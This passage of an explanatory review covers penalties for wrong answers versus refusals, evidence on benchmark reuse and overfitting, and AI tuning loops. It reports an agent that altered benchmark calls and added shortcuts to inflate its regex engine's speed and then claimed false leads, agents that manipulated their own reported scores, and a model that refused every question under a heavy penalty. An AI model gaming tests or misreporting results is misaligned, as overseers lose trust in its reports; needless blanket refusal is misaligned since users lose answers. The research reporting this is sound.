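Mehta's main experiment, on 50 tasks with unfixed bugs, shows a different problem with counting refusals. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and fixed the bug in 44% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted one in 70% of runs and fixed the bug in 50%. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong patch, GPT-5 would score −12 per 100 runs and Gemini about +30. But on one task, Gemini submitted nothing because it repeated the same few commands until it reached its limit of 250 steps, in all five runs. Under this rule, a system that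 gets stuck scores 0, the same as one that recognises its limits, although the user of the stuck system waits longer and may learn nothing about why it failed.

### Are penalties arbitrary?

The harm from a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and concede that no evaluator could set a realistic penalty for every case. They argue that an unrealistic penalty can still be fair if the instructions state it. A good system can then adapt to any confidence threshold, even a random one. This works for exams, but they also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

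A developer comparing two versions of one system needs only a rough penalty for wrong answers. The answer patterns break even at a penalty of 0.63 points, so the developer only has to decide whether a wrong answer deserves more than that. For a library's closing times, it probably does, because a wrong answer may mean a wasted journey. Using plain accuracy is also a choice of penalty, since it sets the penalty to zero. By the same calculation, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA only if the penalty is less than about 0.08 points.

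Refusals cost users something too. A user who gets no answer has to search elsewhere or may give up. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal costs r and a wrong answer costs w. Answering is then better than refusing if p − (1 − p)w > −r, which gives

$$p > \frac{w-r}{1+w}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a refusal scores 0, the system should answer when it is more than 75% sure. If a refusal loses 1 point instead, the threshold falls to 50%.

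Even a well-calibrated system may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with almost perfectly calibrated confidence scores. The scores of right and wrong answers overlapped, as they do in real models. In the simulation, cutting wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5% also cut correct answers from 75% to about 35%. Better confidence estimates or more knowledge would reduce this loss, but changing the confidence threshold for answering would only trade fewer wrong answers for fewer correct ones, or the reverse.

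A large enough penalty for wrong answers makes refusing every question the best strategy. On the invented exam, the original system would score below zero with any penalty above 6, so a penalty of 9 would rank it below a system that never answers, which scores zero. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing every question. Setting a minimum coverage prevents this, and so does including questions that the system should be able to answer.

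Blanket caution can also fail because it doesn't distinguish between cases. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) studied coding agents that received complaints about their work, some of them mistaken. Standard agents edited code after more than half of the mistaken complaints. In a small test, instructing one model to stand firm made it ignore 54% to 70% of valid bug reports. A better method was to have the agent record which parts of the code it had tested before it read the complaint. This cut unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%, and in the small test the agent attempted a fix after every valid report.

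### When plain accuracy is the right measure

If a refusal is as bad for a user as a wrong answer, then w = r and the threshold above is zero, so the system should always answer and accuracy is the right score. This is roughly the case when users can check answers with almost no effort, for example by trying a suggested password or running a program against a complete set of tests. Mohamadi and colleagues note that checking can take milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof, so an error that is harmless in one use can be harmful in another.

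Accuracy also works when a system must always answer, as when a machine must put every letter into one of several bins. If two systems refuse the same number of questions, the one with more correct answers has fewer wrong ones, so scoring with any penalty for wrong answers gives the same ranking as accuracy.

Accuracy can also measure how much a system knows, if the instructions ask for a best guess on every question. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower in the original comparison because it declined questions that it could sometimes guess correctly.

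## Why many reused benchmarks stay informative

Popular machine learning benchmarks can stay informative after years of repeated tuning. For about a decade, researchers tested many models on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and studied each other's scores before deciding what to try next. In the worst case, that much reuse could make scores meaningless, but two large checks in 2019 found that higher scores still meant better models.

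Both checks cover image classifiers and other models built by 2019, before developers began tuning prompts and harnesses around large language models. They are still the best evidence that heavy reuse doesn't have to cause heavy overfitting.

### Public and private scores in 120 competitions

Kaggle splits its secret test data into two portions, one for the running public score and one for the final private score. Entrants do not know which examples are in which portion. If the split is random, a submission should score about the same on both unless the entrants have overfitted to the public one.

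Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy. In 33 of these, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. In the other, the organisers confirmed a problem with how they had split the data.

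One speech-recognition competition had 24,263 submissions (k) and only 3,171 public test examples (n). Because √(k/n) is above 1, worst-case theory doesn't limit how much the submissions could overfit. But among the top 10% of submissions, private scores were slightly higher than public ones. In another large competition, the best submissions scored about one point higher on the public portion than on the private one.

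Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting with a finer test. They calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts, especially among the top submissions, and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But with some 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, and many submissions came from similar models, so their gaps were not independent.

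Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting was not a significant danger in these competitions. They also questioned whether limiting test set reuse makes machine learning more reliable, because badly split data had caused larger gaps.

This conclusion is less reassuring for a developer with 100 frozen questions, because the outliers are the competitions that most resemble a small in-house evaluation. Five of the accuracy competitions had much higher public scores than private ones on average. One was the competition with the faulty split. Of the other four, one took its test data from only seven people, one had 90 public examples, and two had 209 and 100 private examples. Roelofs and colleagues reasonably treated these as outliers, because small portions give noisy scores, and they suggested using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

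Entrants also saw only a total score, never the reference answers, and the thousands of submissions came from many teams. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when one developer reads every failed question and writes a pattern for it.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets that no published model could have adapted to. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the same larger collection of images, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done before. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000.

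Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
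| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A drop of 11 points looks like overfitting. But later models had more opportunity to adapt to the original images, so if overfitting had caused the drop, they should have lost the most. Instead, they lost slightly less. The new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2 \;\text{ (ImageNet)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7 \;\text{ (CIFAR-10)}$$

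A model that was 10 points better on the original ImageNet images was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a 10-point lead grew to about 17 points. If the later gains had come from overfitting, they would have shrunk on new images.

With 10,000 new images, luck could explain only about one point of the drop. The most likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of images. The versions differed in how readily workers had agreed that a picture showed the named object, but all three had correct labels. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. A small difference in how people choose the images can move scores by about 14 points without any overfitting.

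Recht and colleagues could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy on new data by the same amount, because it would leave both the order and the slope unchanged. Ruling it out requires test data from one source, split at random. Most of the Kaggle competitions had such a split, and the gaps in those competitions were small.

### Rankings survive better than scores

A new test set can lower every model's score without changing how the models rank. A reliable ranking is enough for much research, because researchers largely justify new methods by showing that they beat the best existing one on a benchmark, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). But a developer who tells users that a system is right 90% of the time needs the score itself to be accurate.

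In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, because they carry over to new data much better than scores do. His example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that its makers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

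Hardt does not extend this reassurance to language models. Their developers train them on huge collections of web text, so one model may rank above a better one because its training data included more material resembling the test. Many language-model benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. Hardt helped write the Kaggle study, but Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken", though fixable.

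Rankings of current systems can stay similar on unseen tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-out ones. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, which means about 280 of the 300 pairs of entries kept their order. However, the benchmark was new, so developers had not spent years tuning against it.

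Rankings also become unreliable if only one of two systems has overfitted. In the invented example, the system with thirty answer patterns and the system with the date-format repair both scored 90% on the frozen set, but the repaired system scored 9.4 points higher on the hidden exam.

### Similar mistakes and many classes

Many reused benchmarks may stay informative partly because models make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. The average pair agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. On 27.8% of the images every model was right, and on 4.7% every model was wrong. Shared mistakes make it less likely that one model outscores the others by luck.

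The size of ImageNet's test set also matters. With 50,000 test images, the standard calculation guarantees, with 95% probability, that the scores of 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of their true accuracy. Mania and colleagues found that similarity between models raises the number of models covered about fourfold. The guarantee covers only models chosen in advance, but Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models that an automated search chose adaptively.

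A developer who keeps adding answer patterns can still overfit, even though successive versions are so similar that they give the same answer to nearly every question. Each pattern gains a point on the frozen set of 100 questions, so after thirty patterns the developer has gained 30 points. If the patterns are bad, most of those points will not carry over to new questions.

Having many possible answers may also help, since Feldman and colleagues proved that overfitting from total scores alone gets harder as the number of possible answers grows. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the forty Kaggle competitions that used AUC, a measure normally for tasks with two classes, also showed little overfitting.

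In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) found these explanations unsatisfying. They doubted that the result about many classes applies to real benchmarks, because it assumes an artificial distribution of labels. They also objected that the strongest guarantees based on model similarity require models to make independent mistakes on hard examples, which is difficult to verify. Mania and colleagues acknowledged that real models do not quite meet this condition. Arora and Zhang thought it was impossible to test another proposed explanation, that researchers make little use of results more than a year or two old.

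### Successful methods with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation starts with the length of the description needed to reproduce a model. An image classifier may have millions of parameters, but other researchers need only its design, training settings and training data to reproduce it.

To measure the recipe's length, Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knows everything that anyone knew when the test set was created, and nothing discovered since. They call the method Rip van Winkle's Razor, after the character who sleeps for many years. The referee would understand an instruction to use momentum, an old training technique, but would need a full explanation of batch normalisation, which researchers invented later and may have adopted because it raised benchmark scores.

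The recipe's length is the number of bits this referee needs to reproduce the result. A description of k bits can specify at most 2ᵏ models. The referee has learned nothing about the test set except through the description, so all of these models count as fixed in advance. The worst-case inflation is then of order √(k/n), as it is for k keep-or-drop decisions, but here k is the length of the final recipe. A method that takes one line to describe therefore has a small bound even if it was chosen after ten thousand experiments.

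Arora and Zhang estimated that the recipe for ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model, takes 426 bits to describe. The model's five best guesses missed the right label on 4.49% of the 50,000 test images, and the bound puts this error rate at no more than 7.39% on new images. This assumes that an earlier model, AlexNet, did not depend on the test set. Without that assumption, the recipe grows to 729 bits and the bound rises to 8.49%.

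### Passing a method through 32 tokens

The imaginary referee has no memory of the test set, and an AI agent can be given the same limitation. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used such agents to test the argument experimentally in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Every agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

1. An explorer tried up to several hundred changes to a training program. After each, it saw the new model's score on a validation set, but not the validation examples.
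2. Each time the explorer beat its previous best, a compressor read its records and described the successful method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only this description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation set or to the explorer's code.

The researchers counted a method as reproduced if the explorer's validation result was at most 5% better than the reproducer's, in relative terms. The table gives the results for 32 tokens.

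| Task | Validation cases | Improvements reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census records | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Training an image generator | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting which of two replies people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
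| Training a language model on Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

Thirty-eight of the 41 improvements survived, and the count was the same with 64 tokens. The explorers' scores on a separate holdout set also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight tasks, so there was no visible overfitting.

The descriptions were so short because the reproducer already had extensive knowledge of machine learning. One description for the film reviews named a ready-made language model and listed a few training settings. The Wikipedia method involved about 30 non-standard choices, but the compressor wrote them in dense shorthand. Performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, which left no room for settings such as the batch size.

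The 5% tolerance makes some of these tests easy to pass. On the film reviews, reproducers given a blank description averaged 91.1%. In a related experiment, an explorer told only whether each change had improved the score finished at 94.3%, so the blank description would have been close enough to pass. The gene data give a stricter test, since reproducers scored 61.8% with a blank description and the related explorer reached 74.9%.

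The reproducer, Claude, also differs somewhat from Arora and Zhang's referee. It learned from years of research that used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it already knows which methods do well on them. It may have seen some of the validation examples too. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but they cannot rule it out. The synthetic gene data avoid most of the problem.

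Large validation sets also limited overfitting. For a score of 75% on 20,000 cases, the standard error is 0.3 points, so picking the best of 300 equally good models would inflate the score by less than a point.

Some research agents do show a gap between validation and test performance. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions for AI agents. Choosing each final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to reuse of the validation set and to agents that manipulated their own reported scores. Part of the difference would occur without either problem, because choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test.

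### Agents told to maximise the validation score

If short descriptions protect against overfitting, a gain from overfitting should not fit into one. Bertran and colleagues tested this by telling explorers, which could read every validation example and its answer, to maximise validation performance by any means. For several tasks, the researchers also shrank the validation set, for instance from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels.

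The explorers soon began training on the validation data. Of 102 improvements, 38 were overfitted, with a validation result more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. The researchers then gave fresh reproducers descriptions of up to 128 tokens. Failure to reproduce a result to within 5% identified all 38 overfitted results and wrongly flagged six of the other 64.

This is weaker support for the theory than it appears from the numbers. The explorers had cheated by training on the validation examples, which the reproducers did not have, so even a perfect description of the method would not have let them reproduce the result. The experiment shows that the check catches blatant overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the check would catch overfitting that builds up gradually from hundreds of honest decisions.

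### What the bound guarantees

Bertran and colleagues also give a formula for the protection. Let B be the maximum number of tokens in the description, V the number of different tokens available and n the number of validation cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the reproduced model's validation accuracy and its true accuracy is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln V + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

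The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, with the number of possible descriptions in place of the number of variants. There are at most V^(B+1) descriptions of up to B tokens, and the natural logarithm of that bound is (B + 1) ln V.

Take 5,000 validation cases, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, so that δ = 0.05. Then ln V is 10.82 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. For a 32-token description, the limit is

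$$\sqrt{\frac{33 \times 10.82 + 3.69}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.19$$

or 19 points either way. For a list of answer patterns that takes 1,200 tokens, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}201 \times 10.82 + 3.69}{10{,}000}} \approx 1.14$$

or 114 points. Accuracy can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so this guarantees nothing. To get back to 19 points, the developer would need about 180,000 cases. On a frozen set of only 100 questions, any description longer than 17 tokens exceeds 100 points.

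The bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. With 50,000 possible tokens, each token counts as 15.6 bits, but shorthand for training settings probably carries much less information. If it carried 3 bits per token, the limit for 32 tokens would be about 8 points instead of 19. The limit for 1,200 tokens would still be 50 points.

Exceeding the bound does not prove overfitting. A library could have a very long list of correct closing times that the developer copied from the official timetable. The list's length would not matter much, because the information did not come from the frozen set. Someone who had the timetable would need only a short description, such as "answer from the timetable".

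A growing list of exceptions written from failed questions lacks the protection that short descriptions give, because each new entry carries more information from the frozen set into the system. Thirty answer patterns of 40 tokens each make a 1,200-token list, while the date-format repair might take ten tokens to describe. This conclusion is an inference from the theory, since Bertran and colleagues studied agents that wrote training programs, not handwritten patterns.

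## What happened when AI agents tuned systems against a fixed set

AI agents can now do the case-by-case work that developers used to do by hand. An agent runs a system on a set of tasks, reads the records of the failures and proposes an edit to the system. It then reruns the tasks and keeps the edit if the score rises. Because the loop can run for weeks, it can pass far more information from a frozen set into the system than a person who reads thirty failed questions can.

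In most of the recent experiments, the system being tuned is also an AI agent, and the edits change its harness but not the model's weights.

### How a tuning loop can store individual cases

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the loop into four stages:

1. Run the current harness on development tasks and look for the causes of failures.
2. Have an AI model propose changes to the harness.
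3. Test the changed versions and drop those that don't help.
4. Adopt the best survivor as the starting point for the next round.

In the simplest loops, the third stage uses the same tasks as the first and checks only whether the score went up.

A harness can contain any text or code, including a lookup table, so the loop can store individual cases in it. According to Shah and Kathrotia, unrestricted searches often produce rules for particular tasks, fragile keyword triggers and long chains of retries. The agent proposing the edits usually reads full records of the failed attempts, which contain much more information than a total score.

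A single failure is weak evidence of what needs changing. It may come from a random slip, such as a mistyped search expression, or from a real fault in the harness, such as a command line that loses track of the current folder. An agent that sees only one record can't tell which, and may add a rule against a problem that would not have recurred. Over many rounds, the instructions get longer and begin to contradict each other.

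A loop can guard against overfitting by making only changes that are supported by several tasks. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that reproduce security flaws in software. The method criticizes the agent's work on each task, groups similar criticisms, and edits the instructions only when similar criticisms arise on several tasks. It stops when new criticisms become repetitive or have little support.

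With fewer than 200 training tasks, the method raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 38% to 55%. The instructions it wrote for this model also raised the larger GPT-5.4's success rate from 49% to 62%, so they were not just workarounds for GPT-5.4-mini. This result does not show whether the instructions would help with other kinds of task.

### Five tuned harnesses on other benchmarks

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested how well the gains from tuning loops carry over. They used five methods to tune the harness of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, on 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark. Four were existing methods (Meta-Harness, HarnessX, TTHE and AHE). The fifth was their own RRSI, short for regularized recursive self-improvement, which restricts the edits a loop may make.

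All five started from the same harness and could try the same number of candidates. Xia and colleagues then ran the finished harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of professional work that the tuning had not used. The table gives the change from the starting harness, in percentage points.

| Method | The 120 tuned tasks | 40 new tasks from the same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
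|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

RRSI improved the agent least on the tuned tasks but by far the most on the other benchmarks. Two of the existing methods made the agent perform worse on the other benchmarks than it had before tuning.

Xia and colleagues call this overfitting, but the harnesses had adapted to Harvey LAB as a whole more than to the 120 particular tasks, so it is mostly a different problem from overfitting to a frozen set. The 40 new legal tasks are the closest thing here to a hidden test set, and the existing methods kept most of their gains on them. Only Meta-Harness lost much, 1.3 of its 3.6 points, and with 40 tasks that could be chance. For comparison, the 95% interval for RRSI's 2.3-point gain on the same tasks runs from 0.9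 to 3.8. A developer whose users bring similar legal work would have kept most of the improvement.

The finished harnesses fit this explanation. The existing methods did not write task names into them, but Meta-Harness added a compulsory 730-word working method that restated how Harvey LAB grades documents. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions. Roughly 1,000 of those words apply only to documents with tracked changes, and the model has to read them on every task, even on a benchmark without such documents.

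Xia and colleagues also used RRSI to tune harnesses for coding and engineering design. The coding harness gained 6.0 points on the benchmark used for tuning and 1.8 on another. The engineering harness gained 4.9 and 4.3, respectively. They repeated every RRSI run, and the two averages on the three professional benchmarks were almost the same, 43.6 and 43.7. They give only one result for each of the existing methods, so it is less clear how much those results depend on luck.

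### How RRSI restricts edits

Before RRSI scores a proposed change, a second AI model called the critic reads the code and text that would change. It rejects anything containing task names, particular values or answers, or logic that suits only the benchmark used for tuning. This removes case-specific edits before a high score can make the loop keep them.

There is little evidence of how well the critic works. In the coding run, it screened 38 candidates and rejected one, for misidentifying the part of the harness it changed. The critic may have discouraged case-specific edits, or the proposing model may not have written any.

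RRSI also limits how many separate edits a candidate can combine. The limit starts at three or four and falls to one by the end of the run. With one edit per candidate, the loop can attribute a change in the score to that edit.

To avoid rewarding luck, Xia and colleagues first ran the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varied, and set an allowance for that variation. For coding, the allowance was three successes in 178 attempts, or 1.7 points. The loop rejects any candidate that falls below the best score so far by more than the allowance. A candidate that gains more than the allowance may use more tokens, in proportion to the gain. A coding candidate with a smaller gain gets no credit for it and needs another merit, such as a lower cost.

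Two candidates in the first coding round included an instruction for the agent to check its work before finishing. The loop kept the one that gained 3.9 points and rejected the other because it used 26% more tokens for a gain of 1.7 points.

The last restriction is pruning. If edits to one part of the harness, such as its memory, have not raised the score in the last four or five rounds, the loop prompts the proposing model to delete what it added there.

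In the legal run, RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits over 20 rounds. Three of them check the finished document for faults, such as a figure from the source material that appears in none of the files. These checks make sense for almost any work with documents, which probably explains why they helped on the other benchmarks.

Xia and colleagues then removed the restrictions in two groups, those on proposing edits and those on accepting them.

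| Version | Tuned tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Restrictions on proposing only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Restrictions on accepting only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| Both | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

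Without restrictions, the loop scored 2.3 points higher on the tuned tasks and 3.3 points lower on the other benchmarks. The score on new legal tasks hardly changed. Because each group contains several restrictions, the experiment can't isolate the individual effects of the critic, the edit limit or the pruning.

### Rules that damaged tasks already solved

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Then Revise*, tested an agent that handled customer-service conversations for a simulated shop. A loop tuned the agent's harness on 50 tasks, and they measured the result on 65 others of the same kind.

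A tuning loop first wrote prompt rules, or code that checks an action before the agent changes a shop's database. In six versions of this experiment, the selected rules or code changed the score on new tasks by between −3.0 and +0.2 points. The rules written to correct failures raised success by 2.3 to 3.3 points on tasks the agent had failed before, but lowered it by 26 points on tasks it had solved.

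Some of that 26-point loss may be chance. With an unchanged harness, 63% of tasks succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so tasks picked because they had succeeded will tend to do worse next time, and those picked because they had failed will tend to do better. This makes the small gain on the previously failed tasks even less impressive.

The loop did much better when it could only write code that sets how much reasoning the model does at each step. Of 180 such programs, 172 beat the starting harness on the new tasks. A method that revised programs when they used too many tokens gained 11.6 points on average. Setting the model to medium effort throughout gained 9.1 points, and the difference between the resulting scores was not statistically significant. The gains probably carried over because extra reasoning helps with new tasks as well as old ones.

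### The regex engine

In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu describes an experiment in which an AI agent built a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns such as "any three digits followed by a full stop". The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in a loop for about a month, trying to beat the Rust programming language's engine on rebar, a large collection of speed tests. Luu told it not to overfit but hardly supervised it.

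The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as Rust's. Luu then timed it on tests the agent had not tuned against, which were written for the search tool ripgrep. It was 10 times slower than Rust's engine, even leaving out the cases that were too slow for him to wait for.

Luu next told the agent that a holdout set existed and that he would judge the engine on it. After further work, the engine was only 2.4 times slower on the ripgrep tests, and 4 times slower on the tests he thought mattered most. The message may have caused the improvement, but Luu doesn't describe a run where the agent had the same extra time without the message. He says he has not tried enough examples to know whether telling an agent about a holdout set works in general.

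Before publishing, Luu found that the lead on rebar was false too. The agent had changed how the tests called its engine, which allowed extra optimisations. When he corrected this, the engine was 1.5 times slower than Rust's. After a few more hours of tuning, the agent reported that its engine was 1.28 times faster, but Luu found more shortcuts within a minute of checking. In one test, the search pattern normally matches the whole text exactly once, so the engine returned the number of matches without reading the text. Without the shortcuts, the engine was 1.4 times slower than Rust's. The agent then worked overnight and reported that its engine was 1.5 times faster, a claim Luu did not investigate.

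Cheating and overfitting both made the engine look better than it was. The agent cheated by changing the test itself, and correcting for that moved the result from 1.4 times faster to 1.5 times slower, a factor of 2.1. The engine was 1.5 times slower on rebar but 2.4 times slower on the ripgrep tests, a further factor of 1.6. Overfitting may explain this second difference, though the two collections also test different things.

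Luu warns that all these numbers are rough. He aimed to write the post in about half an hour. He also found an error in each of two benchmarks after a minute or two of looking, which suggested there were more. The agent kept changing the engine, so the figures come from different versions of it.

### Memorisation or noise in machine-learning competitions

In 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that choosing research agents' competition entries by test score raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Earlier researchers also found that results got worse when agents searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting.

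Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, including Toledo, later concluded in *AIRA2* (2026) that noisy evaluation caused the decline. In the earlier set-up, each agent divided the data in its own way, scored its own work and reported the result. A lucky split could make a poor solution score higher than a good one, and the search would then build on the poor one. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score regardless of the data.

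Researchers recreated the old set-up and scored the agents on how they ranked against the human entrants, with 100 meaning first place. The average was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, so two more days of searching did not raise the average. With fixed data and a protocol that showed agents only a total score, the averages were 71.8 and 76.0.

Entries chosen by their score on the data that guided the agents' search kept improving over time. They should have become worse if the agents had been memorising that data. Choosing entries by their score on data the search had never used made little difference.

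This is good evidence against memorisation in these competitions. But choosing a solution because of a lucky score is still the winner's curse, which also inflates the score of the best of twenty equally good prompts. The new protocol changed several things at once. It also kept the agents from reading individual failures, so the result may not apply to loops that do read them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that real overfitting could still appear as agents get more computing power.

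### A DNA search that went too far

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs to find DNA motifs, the short sequences that particular proteins bind to. The agents tuned their programs against a quick proxy test with 15 synthetic datasets. Smith later scored saved versions on a benchmark of 53 datasets that used real stretches of the human genome for comparison. On this benchmark, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

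In one run, the benchmark score rose from 0.816 for an early version to 0.844 midway, then fell to 0.699 for a late version that the agent had heavily tuned to the proxy. Anyone watching only the proxy would have chosen the late version. This was the steepest fall in the study, but in another run the benchmark score rose from 0.859 to 0.874.

Picking the program with the highest proxy score could cause the same failure, even without repeated tuning. Smith collected 114 programs, each written by an agent in a single attempt. Up to a proxy score of about 0.87, programs that did better on the proxy also tended to do better on the benchmark. But the program with the highest proxy score did very badly on the benchmark. The more programs Smith chose from, the more likely Smith was to pick that one, so choosing from more programs gave a worse benchmark result on average. Another 83 programs, written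 from a different prompt, included no program like this, and choosing from more of them improved the result.

The proxy and the benchmark used different kinds of data. As with the legal harnesses, some of the fall from 0.844 to 0.699 may therefore come from the change of test rather than from overfitting to 15 datasets.

Tuning on a few datasets can also produce a real improvement, as it did in an earlier search by Smith's agents. The agents received feedback on 15 of 132 datasets. Their program beat STREME, a standard tool, by 0.039 on all 132 datasets and by 0.040 on the 117 not used for feedback.

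### Six weeks of rules added after failures

Rules also accumulate outside benchmarks, when people respond to an agent's mistakes in daily work. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) documents this in a personal collection of files on job applications, language study and household administration. Three AI tools edited the files every day under shared rules. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check after any mistake that seemed likely to recur.

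The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days. It would have grown more without a manual clean-up on day 20, which cut it by about a third. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also put a size limit on the main rule file. That file shrank, but the total did not, because rules moved into other files. The total peaked at 17,366 words four days after the limit was set.

The study lists 118 failures. The same kind of failure recurred after 39 of them and did not recur for at least a week after 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because less than a week of the study remained. The share that recurred could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 93%. A recurrence does not always mean that a rule failed, because 57 of the 118 fixes only corrected a document and added no rule or check.

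The largest group was 48 cases of outdated documents. Wrong file counts appeared after a check was added for files that must change together, and references to scripts that no longer existed appeared after a check was added for the counts. Each check stopped the form of the problem it was written for, but another form appeared within nine days.

One check was meant to block destructive commands, including one that discards unsaved work. It blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, but it missed the real command when someone put an extra option in the middle.

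Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also recreated five past failures on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, running each three times with its fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of these the old mistake never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth, the wrong counts came back in all three runs without the check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. Some rules may therefore remain after they stop being useful, though three runs are too few to show that a mistake will not recur.

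The study covers a single case, in which one person designed the system, ran it, wrote most of the fixes and judged the results. Of the 48 out-of-date documents, 35 were found on one day of intensive checking. The study also has no frozen set or score, so it can show rules accumulating but not a score becoming inflated.

Rule files do grow elsewhere. In research by Chakrabarti on 1,867 software projects, cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, they grew by an average of 226% over their lifetime, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. In a survey of 99 practitioners by Cai and colleagues, 78% of developers said they had changed rules to correct an AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition.

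### Which studies count refusals separately

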